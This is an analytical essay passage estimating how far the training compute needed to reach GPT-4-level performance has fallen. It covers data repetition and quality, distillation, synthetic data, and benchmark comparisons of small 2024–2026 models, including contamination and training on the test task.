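### How much of the GPT-2 saving came from repetition

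Karpathy's replications of GPT-2 suggest that its performance can be matched with 3 to 10 times fewer training tokens. OpenAI probably reached GPT-2's 100 billion training tokens by making about ten passes over a dataset of 10 billion. Karpathy trained on FineWeb-Edu and matched the largest GPT-2's HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion tokens, and the smallest GPT-2's score with fewer than 10 billion.

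Some of this saving comes from not repeating the text. By the 2023 formula, ten passes over 10 billion tokens are worth 78 billion fresh tokens, so repetition lost a factor of only 1.3. Chai and Xiong's threshold implies a larger loss. For the largest GPT-2 it is about 7 passes, so after ten passes the repeated tokens were worth less than half as much as fresh ones. The 100 billion tokens were then worth less than 55 billion fresh ones, a loss of at least a factor of 1.8. That leaves roughly a factor of 2 to 3 for better text and other changes.

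The factor of 10 for the smallest model is harder to interpret because OpenAI trained that model on about 800 tokens per parameter, far past the point where more text helps much. When the learning curve is that flat, a small improvement in quality can look like a large saving in tokens.

### Is most progress data progress?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Epoch AI's newsletter summarises the case. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want models to do. They also spend billions of dollars a year on data, which would be odd if it made little difference. Model designs have changed little. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are nearly six years apart, and if efficiency had improved tenfold each year, the later model would be about a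 million times more efficient. It's hard to see how the changes in design could explain a gain that large.

The newsletter describes Millidge's argument as plausible but incomplete, because some studies try to exclude models trained on other models' text and still find very rapid progress. The argument also doesn't easily explain the speedrun, whose entrants cut the number of training tokens 14-fold without changing the text.

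Gundlach accepts that data matters but thinks developers gained more from using it properly than from finding better text. If OpenAI had collected more text in 2019, repeated it less and known the right balance between model size and data, it could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently on text of the same quality. Gundlach guesses that better text, with the amount held fixed, improved efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 over the period, and that better text and better use of it together did so by a factor of about 10.

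The two positions are compatible if they refer to different measures. Gundlach is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialised benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. For these, a few million well-chosen examples can teach a model something the open web hardly contains. On broad measures, the evidence favours Gundlach's smaller factor, although that factor is a guess with little direct measurement behind it.

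### Why the gain may not appear in loss

Loss and benchmark scores usually improve together when the training text stays the same. The Slowrun model's data efficiency was 12.9 measured by loss and 16 measured by average score on three easy benchmarks. Changing the text can improve one without the other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that better data in general probably improves benchmarks and applications without improving loss.

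Filtering training data for educational text can make a model better at exams while raising its loss on general text, because that loss is an average over everything people write, including recipes, forum arguments, product listings and code. A filter that keeps school-style text removes most of these. Suppose a tenth of the test text is educational, and filtering lowers loss on it by 0.10 but raises loss on everything else by 0.02. Average loss then rises by 0.008, even though the model has become better at exams.

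This affects whether a thousandfold reduction is possible, because a 13-billion-parameter model can store only a limited amount of information. If GPT-4's level is defined by MMLU, the model can use its capacity for the contents of textbooks, but if it is defined by loss on ordinary text, much of that capacity has to go to the rest of the web.

### What this would do to a GPT-4-level run

The table below applies these results to GPT-4's leaked figures. It keeps the model at 280 billion active parameters and, for simplicity, treats all 13 trillion tokens as unique, although some were repeated.

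| Change | Distinct tokens | Tokens read | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 trillion | 13 trillion | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Four passes | 3.5 trillion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Sixteen passes | 1.2 trillion | 20 trillion | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Slowrun methods | 1.0 trillion | 970 trillion | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Text 4 times better | 3.3 trillion | 3.3 trillion | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| Text 4 times better, four passes | 0.9 trillion | 3.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 |
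| Text 12 times better | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 |

A developer could therefore probably train a GPT-4-level model on about a trillion distinct tokens, but the compute needed varies by a factor of nearly 900 depending on the method. The Slowrun row is still optimistic, because that model had 18 parameters per distinct token, and keeping that ratio with a trillion tokens would take 18 trillion parameters and about 10^29 FLOP.

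The rows with better text apply only if the model is judged by benchmarks. A factor of 4 is already generous, because it is the top of Gundlach's range for progress since 2019, and OpenAI had surely done some filtering by 2022. The factor of 12 assumes that a gain measured against 2019's text at 10^19 FLOP would hold against OpenAI's text at a far larger scale. Even with the factor of 12, the run would need 87 times as much compute as the thousandfold target allows.

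A developer aiming at that target has enough text. A model with 13 billion parameters needs about 265 billion tokens, and FineWeb-Edu has five times as many. Repetition could still help by allowing a stricter filter. By the 2023 formula, four passes over 71 billion tokens train a model as well as 265 billion fresh tokens, so the developer could keep only the top 5% or so of FineWeb-Edu. The repeats would add 8% to the compute, so the stricter filter would be worthwhile if the better text saved more compute than that.

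## Distillation and synthetic data

A stronger model can also produce better training text. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model, and some of the largest reported savings in training compute come from this method. Whether these savings count towards a thousandfold reduction depends on whether the total should include the compute used to train the teacher.

### What a teacher adds to each token

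At each position, ordinary text gives a model only the token that came next. A teacher model can supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens. The student's loss is then −Σ q(a) ln p(a), summed over the vocabulary, where q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and p(a) is the student's.

Suppose a sentence begins "She poured the tea into a" and continues with "mug". The teacher might assign a probability of 50% to "cup", 30% to "mug" and 5% to "flask". To estimate that 30% to within 3 percentage points from raw text, a student would need about 230 sentences with the same opening, whereas the teacher supplies the figure with a single sentence. The real saving is far smaller than 230-fold, because models generalise across similar sentences and because the teacher's probabilities are only estimates.

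A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities, as with most closed models, can still train on text the teacher writes. Like ordinary text, this synthetic text gives the student only one answer per token, but its content can be more informative because the developer can ask for worked solutions, textbook chapters or rewritten web pages that spell out steps people usually skip. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* points out that the student trains only on passages the teacher would write, so after a mistake the teacher never makes, it has to continue from unfamiliar text and tends to make further errors. The student can also pick up the teacher's confident style without its accuracy.

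On-policy distillation corrects the student on its own writing:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads it in one pass and calculates the probability it would have given each token.
3. Each token gets a penalty of ln p(student) − ln p(teacher). A token to which the student gave 60% and the teacher 1% has a penalty of about 4.1.
4. The optimiser adjusts the student to make heavily penalised tokens less likely.

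The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the student gets one reward for the whole attempt, such as whether the final answer was right. That reward carries the same amount of information however long the answer is, whereas a teacher gives feedback on every token. Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy caught up in 7 to 10 times fewer steps and with 50 to 100 times less compute, but it was learning strategies that the first model's training had already found. Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as mostly a search for such strategies, and considers pretraining much harder to distil.

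### When distillation beats ordinary pretraining

The best controlled evidence on pretraining comes from Apple's *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), in which Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained student and teacher models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of C4 web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, on text the teachers had not trained on.

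One scaling law for distillation sets the student's loss equal to the teacher's loss plus a gap. The gap shrinks as the student gets more parameters and trains on more tokens. It also depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student would reach by ordinary training. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A better teacher helps up to a point, but beyond it the student gets worse because the teacher's predictions are too hard to imitate. The formula predicts the student's loss to within about 1%.

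If the teacher's compute is not counted and the training budget is modest, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training. Ordinary training catches up given enough tokens, because it is limited only by what the student can learn from the text, whereas distillation is also limited by the teacher's errors. Larger students need more tokens to reach that point.

When the total compute includes training the teacher and the developer wants only one student, ordinary training always produces a better model than distillation for the same compute. The compute used on the teacher could have trained the student for longer. Busbridge and colleagues say this result is expected, since otherwise training a teacher first would beat training directly on the text. Distillation can still be worthwhile if the teacher trains several students or also serves customers.

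Distillation saves only a modest amount of compute even in the favourable case. A student with 10 billion parameters, close to the 13 billion of the thousandfold target, reached a loss of 2.2 with about half the compute of ordinary training, and one with 500 million reached 2.4 with about three quarters. The paper's appendix labels these figures as including the teacher's training, but that contradicts the paper's main finding, so the figures probably exclude it.

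Running the teacher also takes compute. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a teacher with GPT-4's reported 280 billion active parameters would use 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP to process the target run's 265 billion tokens, seven times the run's entire compute budget. A teacher with 22 billion active parameters would use a little over half the budget, and one with 3 billion about 8%.

A developer could try to do without a strong teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that students sometimes outperform weaker teachers, and *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) lists a student that scored 48.8% on HellaSwag when its teacher scored 38.0%. But training even a small teacher for this purpose takes compute, and by the Apple accounting, the developer would do better to use that compute to train the student.

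These results concern loss. The Apple models scored little better than guessing on MMLU, so the experiments can't show how much a teacher improves exam scores. The researchers also didn't test training on text written by the teacher, though they expect their broader findings to hold there too.

### Larger savings on benchmarks

DistilBERT, from 2019, is the usual early example of a smaller model distilled from a larger one, in this case BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The 3% figure probably overstates the savings. DistilBERT took about 720 GPU-hours to train, which is 3% of the time for RoBERTa, a later model that used far more compute than BERT. DistilBERT also started from half of BERT's trained layers, so it inherited much of its ability before training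 began.

Microsoft's Phi series relies on synthetic text instead. The first model, phi-1 (2023), had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 billion tokens of filtered code and web text, plus 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. After about eight passes over this data, or roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP, it scored 50.6% on HumanEval. GPT-4 scored 67.0% with about 50,000 times as much training compute. But phi-1 could do little except write short Python programs, the skill that HumanEval tests and the synthetic exercises taught. Later Phi models have broader abilities and took much more compute to train.

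Alibaba's Qwen3 models use what their developers call strong-to-weak distillation. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the smaller models first train on answers from larger ones and then go through on-policy distillation. The team compared this second step with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model and using only mathematics and code:

| Training | AIME 2024 score | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
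|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 55.6% | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, distillation also raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries from 90.0% to 93.3%. Reinforcement learning left that share unchanged, so the model seems to have learned some things from the teacher model that it would not have learned through reinforcement learning alone.

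Thinking Machines got a similar result with a similar student. Raising its AIME score from 60% to 70% took 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, including the compute the teacher used to read the student's answers. By extrapolation, training on more teacher-written answers instead would have taken 9 times as much compute if those answers already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them first. Counting the compute for writing the answers therefore more than triples the multiplier, and neither multiplier includes the compute used to train the teacher.

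In 2026, leading developers also use distillation to combine skills. In the common method, described in Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a laboratory takes several copies of one pretrained model, makes each an expert in one field by reinforcement learning, and distils them all into a single student. DeepSeek-V4 was built this way, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten teachers. GLM-5, a Chinese model, uses its own earlier versions as teachers to recover skills that later training eroded. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is both teacher and student, with a hint added only to the teacher's prompt.

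*A Brief Overview* (2026) lists the need for a separate, much stronger teacher as a limit of on-policy distillation. These recipes avoid this limit because their teachers are mostly the same size as the student. They show a gain in method that doesn't depend on another laboratory's larger model, but the gain is in post-training, and every student had already been fully pretrained.

### One student, counted both ways

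Qwen3-30B-A3B is roughly level with GPT-4 on exams, although GPT-4 probably knows many more obscure facts. The Qwen model has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Answering without long reasoning, it scores 54.8% on GPQA Diamond, well above GPT-4's 36%. It also scores 84.1% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, while GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the original MMLU. On the trend Li found, a model with 30 billion parameters would answer about 48% of Li's factual questions, compared with GPT-4's 68.6%.

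The *Qwen3 Technical Report* names two possible teachers, one with 22 billion active parameters and one with 32 billion, both trained on the same 36 trillion tokens. Older Qwen2.5 models, trained on half as many tokens, generated "trillions" of tokens for the training text. The report doesn't give these models' sizes, so the last two rows of this table assume that a 72-billion-parameter model generated 5 trillion tokens.

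| What the running total includes | FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The student's pretraining | 6.5 × 10^23 | 32 times less |
| Plus training the 22-billion teacher | 5.4 × 10^24 | 4 times less |
| Plus training the 32-billion teacher | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.7 times less |
| Plus writing the synthetic text | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 times less |
| Plus training the model that wrote it | 2.1 × 10^25 | About the same |

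The distillation step itself adds very little to the total compute. If the 1,800 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model were on H100s at 40% utilization, they provided about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

The last row is close to GPT-4's total partly by chance. If a 7-billion-parameter model had generated the text, the full total would be about 1.3 × 10^25. Counting all the compute toward one student is also harsh, because the two teachers are products in their own right and helped train six smaller models. Splitting the teachers' training compute equally among those six gives this student a total of 2.6 × 10^24, about an eighth of GPT-4's.

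Even the most generous count falls far short of a thousandfold reduction, because the student's own pretraining used about 31 times the target of 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Alibaba trained the student on far more text than is compute-optimal for its size, so a developer who cared only about training compute could probably manage with less of it.

### Should the teacher's compute count?

The practical reason for leaving out the teacher's training compute is that anyone can download a capable open model. Its developer has already trained it, and doesn't have to train it again for each new student. For a person with a short script and $30,000, or a government worried about what such a person could build, the student's cost is what matters.

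If the compute used to train a public model isn't counted, a GPT-4-level model would need no training compute, because one could be copied. Copying a file doesn't show how little compute a model needs to learn, and distillation is partway between copying and learning. Epoch AI notes that estimates of software progress usually count only the small model's compute, so they show a large efficiency gain when the computation has moved to a larger model. It also notes that distillation doesn't raise the best capability reachable with the largest training budget so far, because no better teacher exists.

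The best project for a developer with a minimal codebase therefore depends on whether the count allows public teachers. If it does, the developer can use part of the compute budget to have an open model write or grade the training text. A teacher with 3 billion active parameters could write all 265 billion tokens with 8% of the target budget. This might be enough to match GPT-4 on a benchmark the developer picks in advance, and phi-1 nearly did so on one benchmark with far less compute. No published run has matched GPT-4 across a broad index at 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

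If the developer may not use outside teacher models, these savings disappear and it has to rely on better methods and human-written text. This stricter version is the better test of how far the compute needed for learning could fall, and it fits the idea of starting without a laboratory's trained models.

Some synthetic data passes the stricter test too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classifies distillation and synthetic text as data improvements, but a commenter on the essay objects that better algorithms produce better synthetic text. The commenter cites AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned entirely from games against itself. When a model generates its own training material, it uses no outside compute, so a fair count only has to include the compute used to generate that material.

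### Model-written text on the web

A developer who avoids teacher models may still get some help from them, because people now publish a lot of model-written text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured how common such text is in a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive from which most open training sets come. They ran two detectors and corrected for the detectors' mistakes using pages from before 2022 and labelled test texts.

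By August 2026, about 24% of web pages contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites, such as large institutions and publishers, and 27.5% on the least linked, such as small businesses and personal pages. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier estimates for single sites: over 5% for new English Wikipedia articles, roughly 40% for articles on Medium and Quora, and about 2.5% for Reddit posts between 2022 and mid-2024.

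These are shares of pages or posts, not of training tokens. If the same share held for tokens, 265 billion tokens from the August 2026 crawl would include about 64 billion from pages that a model had written or edited. That is far more than the 1 billion synthetic tokens in phi-1's training set, though Microsoft designed those to teach, and most web pages have other purposes. Filtering could raise or lower the share, since a filter for educational value might remove a chatbot's advertising copy but keep its explanations.

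Older datasets contain much less model-written text. The first release of FineWeb combines crawls from 2013 to April 2024. The share was only about 7% at the end of that period, by the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report, so the average over all the crawls must be well below that. A nanochat run on FineWeb-Edu probably gets more help from the language model whose ratings trained the filter than from model-written pages. GPT-4 had almost none of this help, because nearly all of its training text dates from before September 2021.

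The model-written pages may reduce the compute needed by an unknown amount, or even increase it if most of them are repetitive or wrong. A direct test would be to run the same training script on equal amounts of similarly filtered text from before 2022 and from 2026, then compare the resulting models' losses on human-written text and their exam scores.

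## Models that have matched GPT-4 with less compute

Several developers have used far less compute than GPT-4 required to train models that match it on some of the tests OpenAI used in 2023. The compute used to train each model is an upper limit on the compute needed for those scores. The table shows the training compute of seven such models, calculated with the 6 × N × D rule, alongside the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

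| Model | Released | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Times less than GPT-4 | Learned from a stronger model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6 | In post-training |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | 9.8 trillion | 8.2 × 10^23 | 26 | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 3 billion | 36 trillion | 6.5 × 10^23 | 32 | Yes |
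| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 3.6 billion | Not disclosed | About 3 × 10^23 | 70 | Not disclosed |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | September 2025 | 3 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 78 | Probably |
| ZAYA1-8B | May 2026 | 0.76 billion | 13.9 trillion | 6.3 × 10^22 | 330 | Yes |
| Instella-MoE | September 2026 | 2.8 billion | 7.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 175 | Yes |

Training gpt-oss-20b took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 40% hardware utilization. This estimate is based on OpenAI's report that the larger gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train and that gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer. Epoch AI also estimates that gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, yet it scores 85% on MMLU, compared with GPT-3's 44%.

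The two smallest runs are from 2026. Zyphra, a San Francisco company, trained ZAYA1-8B, which *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes as built for reasoning from the start. The chip maker AMD trained Instella-MoE, and Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026) released the data mixtures and training code as well as the weights, so other people can repeat the run.

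| Model | MMLU | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 86.4% | 67.0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.1% | 65.2% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.1% (Redux) | – | 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.3% | – | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 92.5% (Redux) | – | 76.7% |
| ZAYA1-8B | – | – | 71.0% |
| Instella-MoE | 81.3% | 87.9% (HumanEval+) | 61.2% (all of GPQA) |

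The last four models write out long reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-V3's first two scores are for its base model, the version before post-training. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with more tests for each program. For ZAYA1-8B, the closest substitute for MMLU is MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. ZAYA1-8B scored 74.2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 64% for GPT-4 Turbo, a later and generally stronger version of GPT-4.

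### A closer count for the smallest model

The 330-fold reduction for ZAYA1-8B is an overestimate, because the 0.76 billion active parameters that Washbourne and colleagues report seem to leave out the model's output table. To choose the next token, a language model multiplies its final result by this table, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. ZAYA1-8B has an unusually large vocabulary of 262,272 tokens and 2,048 numbers per row, so this step uses 537 million parameters for every token. The dimensions given for the experts, attention and routing already add up to about 0.74 billion active parameters, which leaves only about 0.02 billion of the reported total for the table.

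Counting the output table raises ZAYA1-8B's training compute to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Attention adds more, because the model was trained on its last 1.9 trillion tokens in passages of up to 32,000 or 131,000 tokens. If every token attended to everything before it in the passage, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The reinforcement learning probably adds only a few percent. ZAYA1-8B therefore used 140 to 190 times less compute than GPT-4. This is about the same reduction as for Instella-MoE, whose 2.8 billion active parameters appear to include the output table.

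### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's GPT-4 scores on standard academic tests are for the base model. Liu and colleagues tested several small base models on the same six tests, though with somewhat different prompts.

| Test | GPT-4 | Instella-MoE base | Qwen3.5-4B base |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4% | 67.8% | 77.3% |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 95.3% | 79.2% | 77.1% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 96.3% | 83.8% | 93.1% |
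| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 87.5% | 86.5% | 84.6% |
| HumanEval (HumanEval+ for the small models) | 67.0% | 65.7% | 55.8% |
| GSM-8K | 92.0% | 81.5% | 84.4% |

Neither small model equals GPT-4 on any row, although Instella-MoE would probably draw level on the easier, original HumanEval. The match on exams comes later in training. Moonlight, a model of nearly the same design that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2025, makes this clear. The two base models are almost equal, averaging 76.2% for Moonlight and 76.7% for Instella-MoE over 13 tests. After post-training, which in Instella-MoE's case taught it to reason at length, they are far apart:

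| Test after post-training | Moonlight | Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.1% | 81.3% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 61.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.6% | 76.9% |

Instella-MoE gained 11 points on MMLU over Moonlight even though its base model had scored 3.5 points lower. It probably did not learn that many more facts in post-training. A model that works through the options can rule out wrong ones on many exam questions without recalling the answer.

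### Compute per answer

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so if it has to answer at once, it must solve the problem within that limit. Writing out intermediate steps first lets it work through the problem a little at a time, check the result and try another approach. A small model can then solve problems that would otherwise need a larger one. This reduces training compute but increases the compute used for each answer.

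At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, GPT-4 would use about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP for a 300-token answer. ZAYA1-8B's responses are often much longer, with a median of about 17,600 tokens during one stage of its reinforcement learning.

| Answer | Tokens written | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| ZAYA1-8B, short answer | 300 | 8 × 10^11 |
| ZAYA1-8B, long reasoning | 20,000 | 8.5 × 10^13 |
| GPT-4, short answer | 300 | 1.7 × 10^14 |
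| ZAYA1-8B, many combined attempts | Up to 1.9 million | Over 10^16 |

ZAYA1-8B uses about 100 times as much compute for long reasoning as for a short answer, but still only half as much as GPT-4 uses per answer. It scored 71% on single attempts at GPQA Diamond, so it probably beats GPT-4 on that benchmark even at equal compute per answer.

The last row is a method that Washbourne and colleagues call Markovian RSA:

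1. The model makes 16 separate attempts at a problem, each up to 40,000 tokens long.
2. It keeps only the last 4,000 tokens of reasoning from each attempt.
3. It makes 16 new attempts, each after reading four of these endings chosen at random.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 once more, for 48 attempts in total.

With this method, ZAYA1-8B scored 91.9% on AIME 2025. If every attempt ran to the limit, one answer would take more than 60 times as much compute as a short answer from GPT-4. After about two billion such answers, the extra compute would exceed the amount saved in training.

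A fair comparison should therefore give the compute per answer alongside the training compute, or hold one of them fixed. It should also allow for GPT-4's lack of training in long reasoning. Ho and Berg's estimate that reasoning models save a factor of ten in pretraining compute comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. It compares o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, on GPQA, the MATH collection of competition problems and a mock AIME. If the same factor applies to ZAYA1-8B, its design, data and teachers account for only a factor of 14 to 19. Their contribution may be smaller still, because reasoning methods have improved since o1.

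Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* raised the same problem with estimates of yearly progress that rely on the model trained with the least compute at each level. Whether to remove the tenfold gain from reasoning depends on the question. Reasoning does help someone who wants to match GPT-4's exam scores with little compute, but the gain is weak evidence of how efficiently a model learns from text.

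### Facts, languages and long documents

Small models fall furthest behind GPT-4 on obscure facts. Li's example is the year an organisation was founded. A model can guess the century from context, but picking the exact year from about 500 possibilities takes 9 bits of information, which reasoning can't supply. On Li's trend, a model with 671 billion total parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, could reach GPT-4's score of 68.6%. The trend predicts about 55% for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, 43% for Instella-MoE and 39% for ZAYA1-8B.

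Direct tests show the same weakness. Microsoft reported that Phi-4 scored 3% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while GPT-4o scored 39%. Phi-4 often declines to answer when uncertain, which lowers its score. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored only about 7%, and usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

**Other languages.** OpenAI translated MMLU into 26 languages in 2023. In 24 of them, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 beat every earlier model's English score. The main comparisons for Instella-MoE and ZAYA1-8B use tests in English. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b averages 75.7% on MMLU in 14 other languages, about 10 points below its English score. GPT-4 scored about 80% in most of the languages that both sets of tests covered, so matching GPT-4 in English is weaker evidence of matching it in other languages.

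The original GPT-4 could process 8,192 tokens at once, or 32,768 in a more expensive version. Instella-MoE can process about 65,000, but less reliably. On RULER, a set of tasks such as finding a sentence hidden in a long text, its base model scored 86.2% at 8,000 tokens, compared with about 96% for GPT-4 Turbo, and 70.8% at 64,000.

Liu and colleagues gave up some long-context ability to improve exam results. A late training stage on science and mathematics raised the GSM-8K score from 62.8% to 81.5%, while the average RULER score fell from 83.9% to 79.4%.

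### Newly written questions

Models can also score well because test questions, or close copies of them, were in their training text. New exams can help check for this contamination. Alibaba released Qwen3-4B-Thinking in August 2025 and reported a score of 81% on that year's AIME. Washbourne and colleagues measured 79% for the same model on the 2026 exam, which was written after its release. ZAYA1-8B scored 89.1% on the 2026 exam, but it was released three months after the exam, so the questions could have been in its training text.

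Small models have become good at competition mathematics, where the original GPT-4 was poor. The AMC 10 is an easier contest that students take to qualify for the AIME. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on it, below the 37.5 points given for a blank paper.

Contamination is probably a bigger problem for MMLU and the original HumanEval, which have been online for years. Memorising the right letter for a multiple-choice question is also much easier than memorising a long solution.

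### Training on the test task

A developer can also raise scores legitimately by training on material that resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this *training on the test task* in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It includes adding question-and-answer exercises to pretraining, or choosing web pages by how much they raise benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct form, in which a classifier keeps the tenth of the training text most similar to benchmark questions.

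Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At the same training compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM-8K than older ones. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM-8K. After this training, the newer models' lead fell to about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from chance.

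Two further experiments support the explanation. Giving this practice only to older models recreated the gap, with gains of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM-8K. The second experiment changed the question format. Newer models had no lead on ARC or HellaSwag when the test measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, but led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions had lettered options. On MMLU, the lead almost disappeared without the letters. The newer models were mostly better at multiple choice and did not know much more.

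Before the correction, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models seemed clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and the older Pythia models did no better than guessing at any size. After the same amount of practice, all three families' scores rose with compute along nearly the same line. The apparent progress since November 2023 in the best score at each level of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

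This result matters for a budget of 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP because a small amount of further training can determine whether a model trained with little compute scores near chance or quite well on MMLU. Older models needed about 10^22 FLOP to do better than guessing. After further training on 64,000 examples, the threshold fell to 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

The study covers models from before long reasoning became common. Wang and Heckel (2026) extended the idea to reasoning in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They trained each model on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it when its answer matched the one it gave most often. Before this training, versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had trained to reason beat the base model by 27 points on average, but afterwards the gap almost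 disappeared. Model rankings on two mathematics tests, which had differed, also became much more consistent.

Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, kept a lead, so a strong teacher model seems to add ability as well as familiarity. The two smallest models in the table fit this pattern. Reasoning traces made up 86% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the middle stage of ZAYA1-8B's training and 75% of the 660 billion tokens that followed.

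This may not prove that the gains are an illusion, because the practice is itself reinforcement learning and may teach the base model to reason instead of just revealing what it could already do. Either way, supplying the missing ability took very little compute, which helps developers on a small budget.

Ideally, a comparison with GPT-4 would apply the correction to both models. GPT-4 saw some GSM-8K problems in training, but it had far less training aimed at benchmarks than a 2026 model gets. With as much, it would probably have scored higher, and some of the cheaper models would no longer match it. Epoch AI expects such training to inflate estimates of progress only somewhat, because some of the skill carries over to other tasks.

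### The largest reduction for each definition

| Definition of GPT-4-level | Cheapest match | Times less compute than GPT-4 | Further cut needed for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | ZAYA1-8B | 140 to 190 | 5 to 7 times |
| HumanEval | Instella-MoE | About 175 | 6 times |
| MMLU | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 78 | 13 times |
| MMLU, without a stronger teacher | DeepSeek-V3's base model | 6 | 160 times |
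| Obscure facts | DeepSeek-V3, on Li's trend | 6 | 160 times |
| Loss on ordinary text | No public comparison | Unknown | Unknown |

The MMLU row uses Qwen3-Next's score on MMLU-Redux, not the original MMLU, but that score of 92.5% is well above GPT-4's MMLU score. Qwen3.5-4B is another possible match, having scored 87.1% on the original MMLU after post-training. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, it would have used only about 24 times less compute than GPT-4.

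On a combined index, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next would probably pass GPT-4, because such indexes include a lot of mathematics, science and coding. That result would mean a 70- to 80-fold reduction in compute. ZAYA1-8B is less certain to pass, because it scored only 36.3% on a test of handling customer requests with software tools, compared with 82.1% for Qwen3.5-4B.

DeepSeek-V3, the entry trained without a teacher model, is the closest to the strict version of the thousandfold question but also the least impressive. Even its pretraining text included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

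### Why a cheaper match may be possible

If a model matches GPT-4, its training compute was enough, given the data and teacher models its developers had. The lack of a match trained with less compute is only weak evidence that more compute is needed, because hardly anyone tries to minimise training compute at this level. Developers instead train small models far past the compute-optimal point to make them cheaper to run. ZAYA1-8B, for example, was trained on about 18,000 tokens per active parameter, compared with the Chinchilla ratio of 20.

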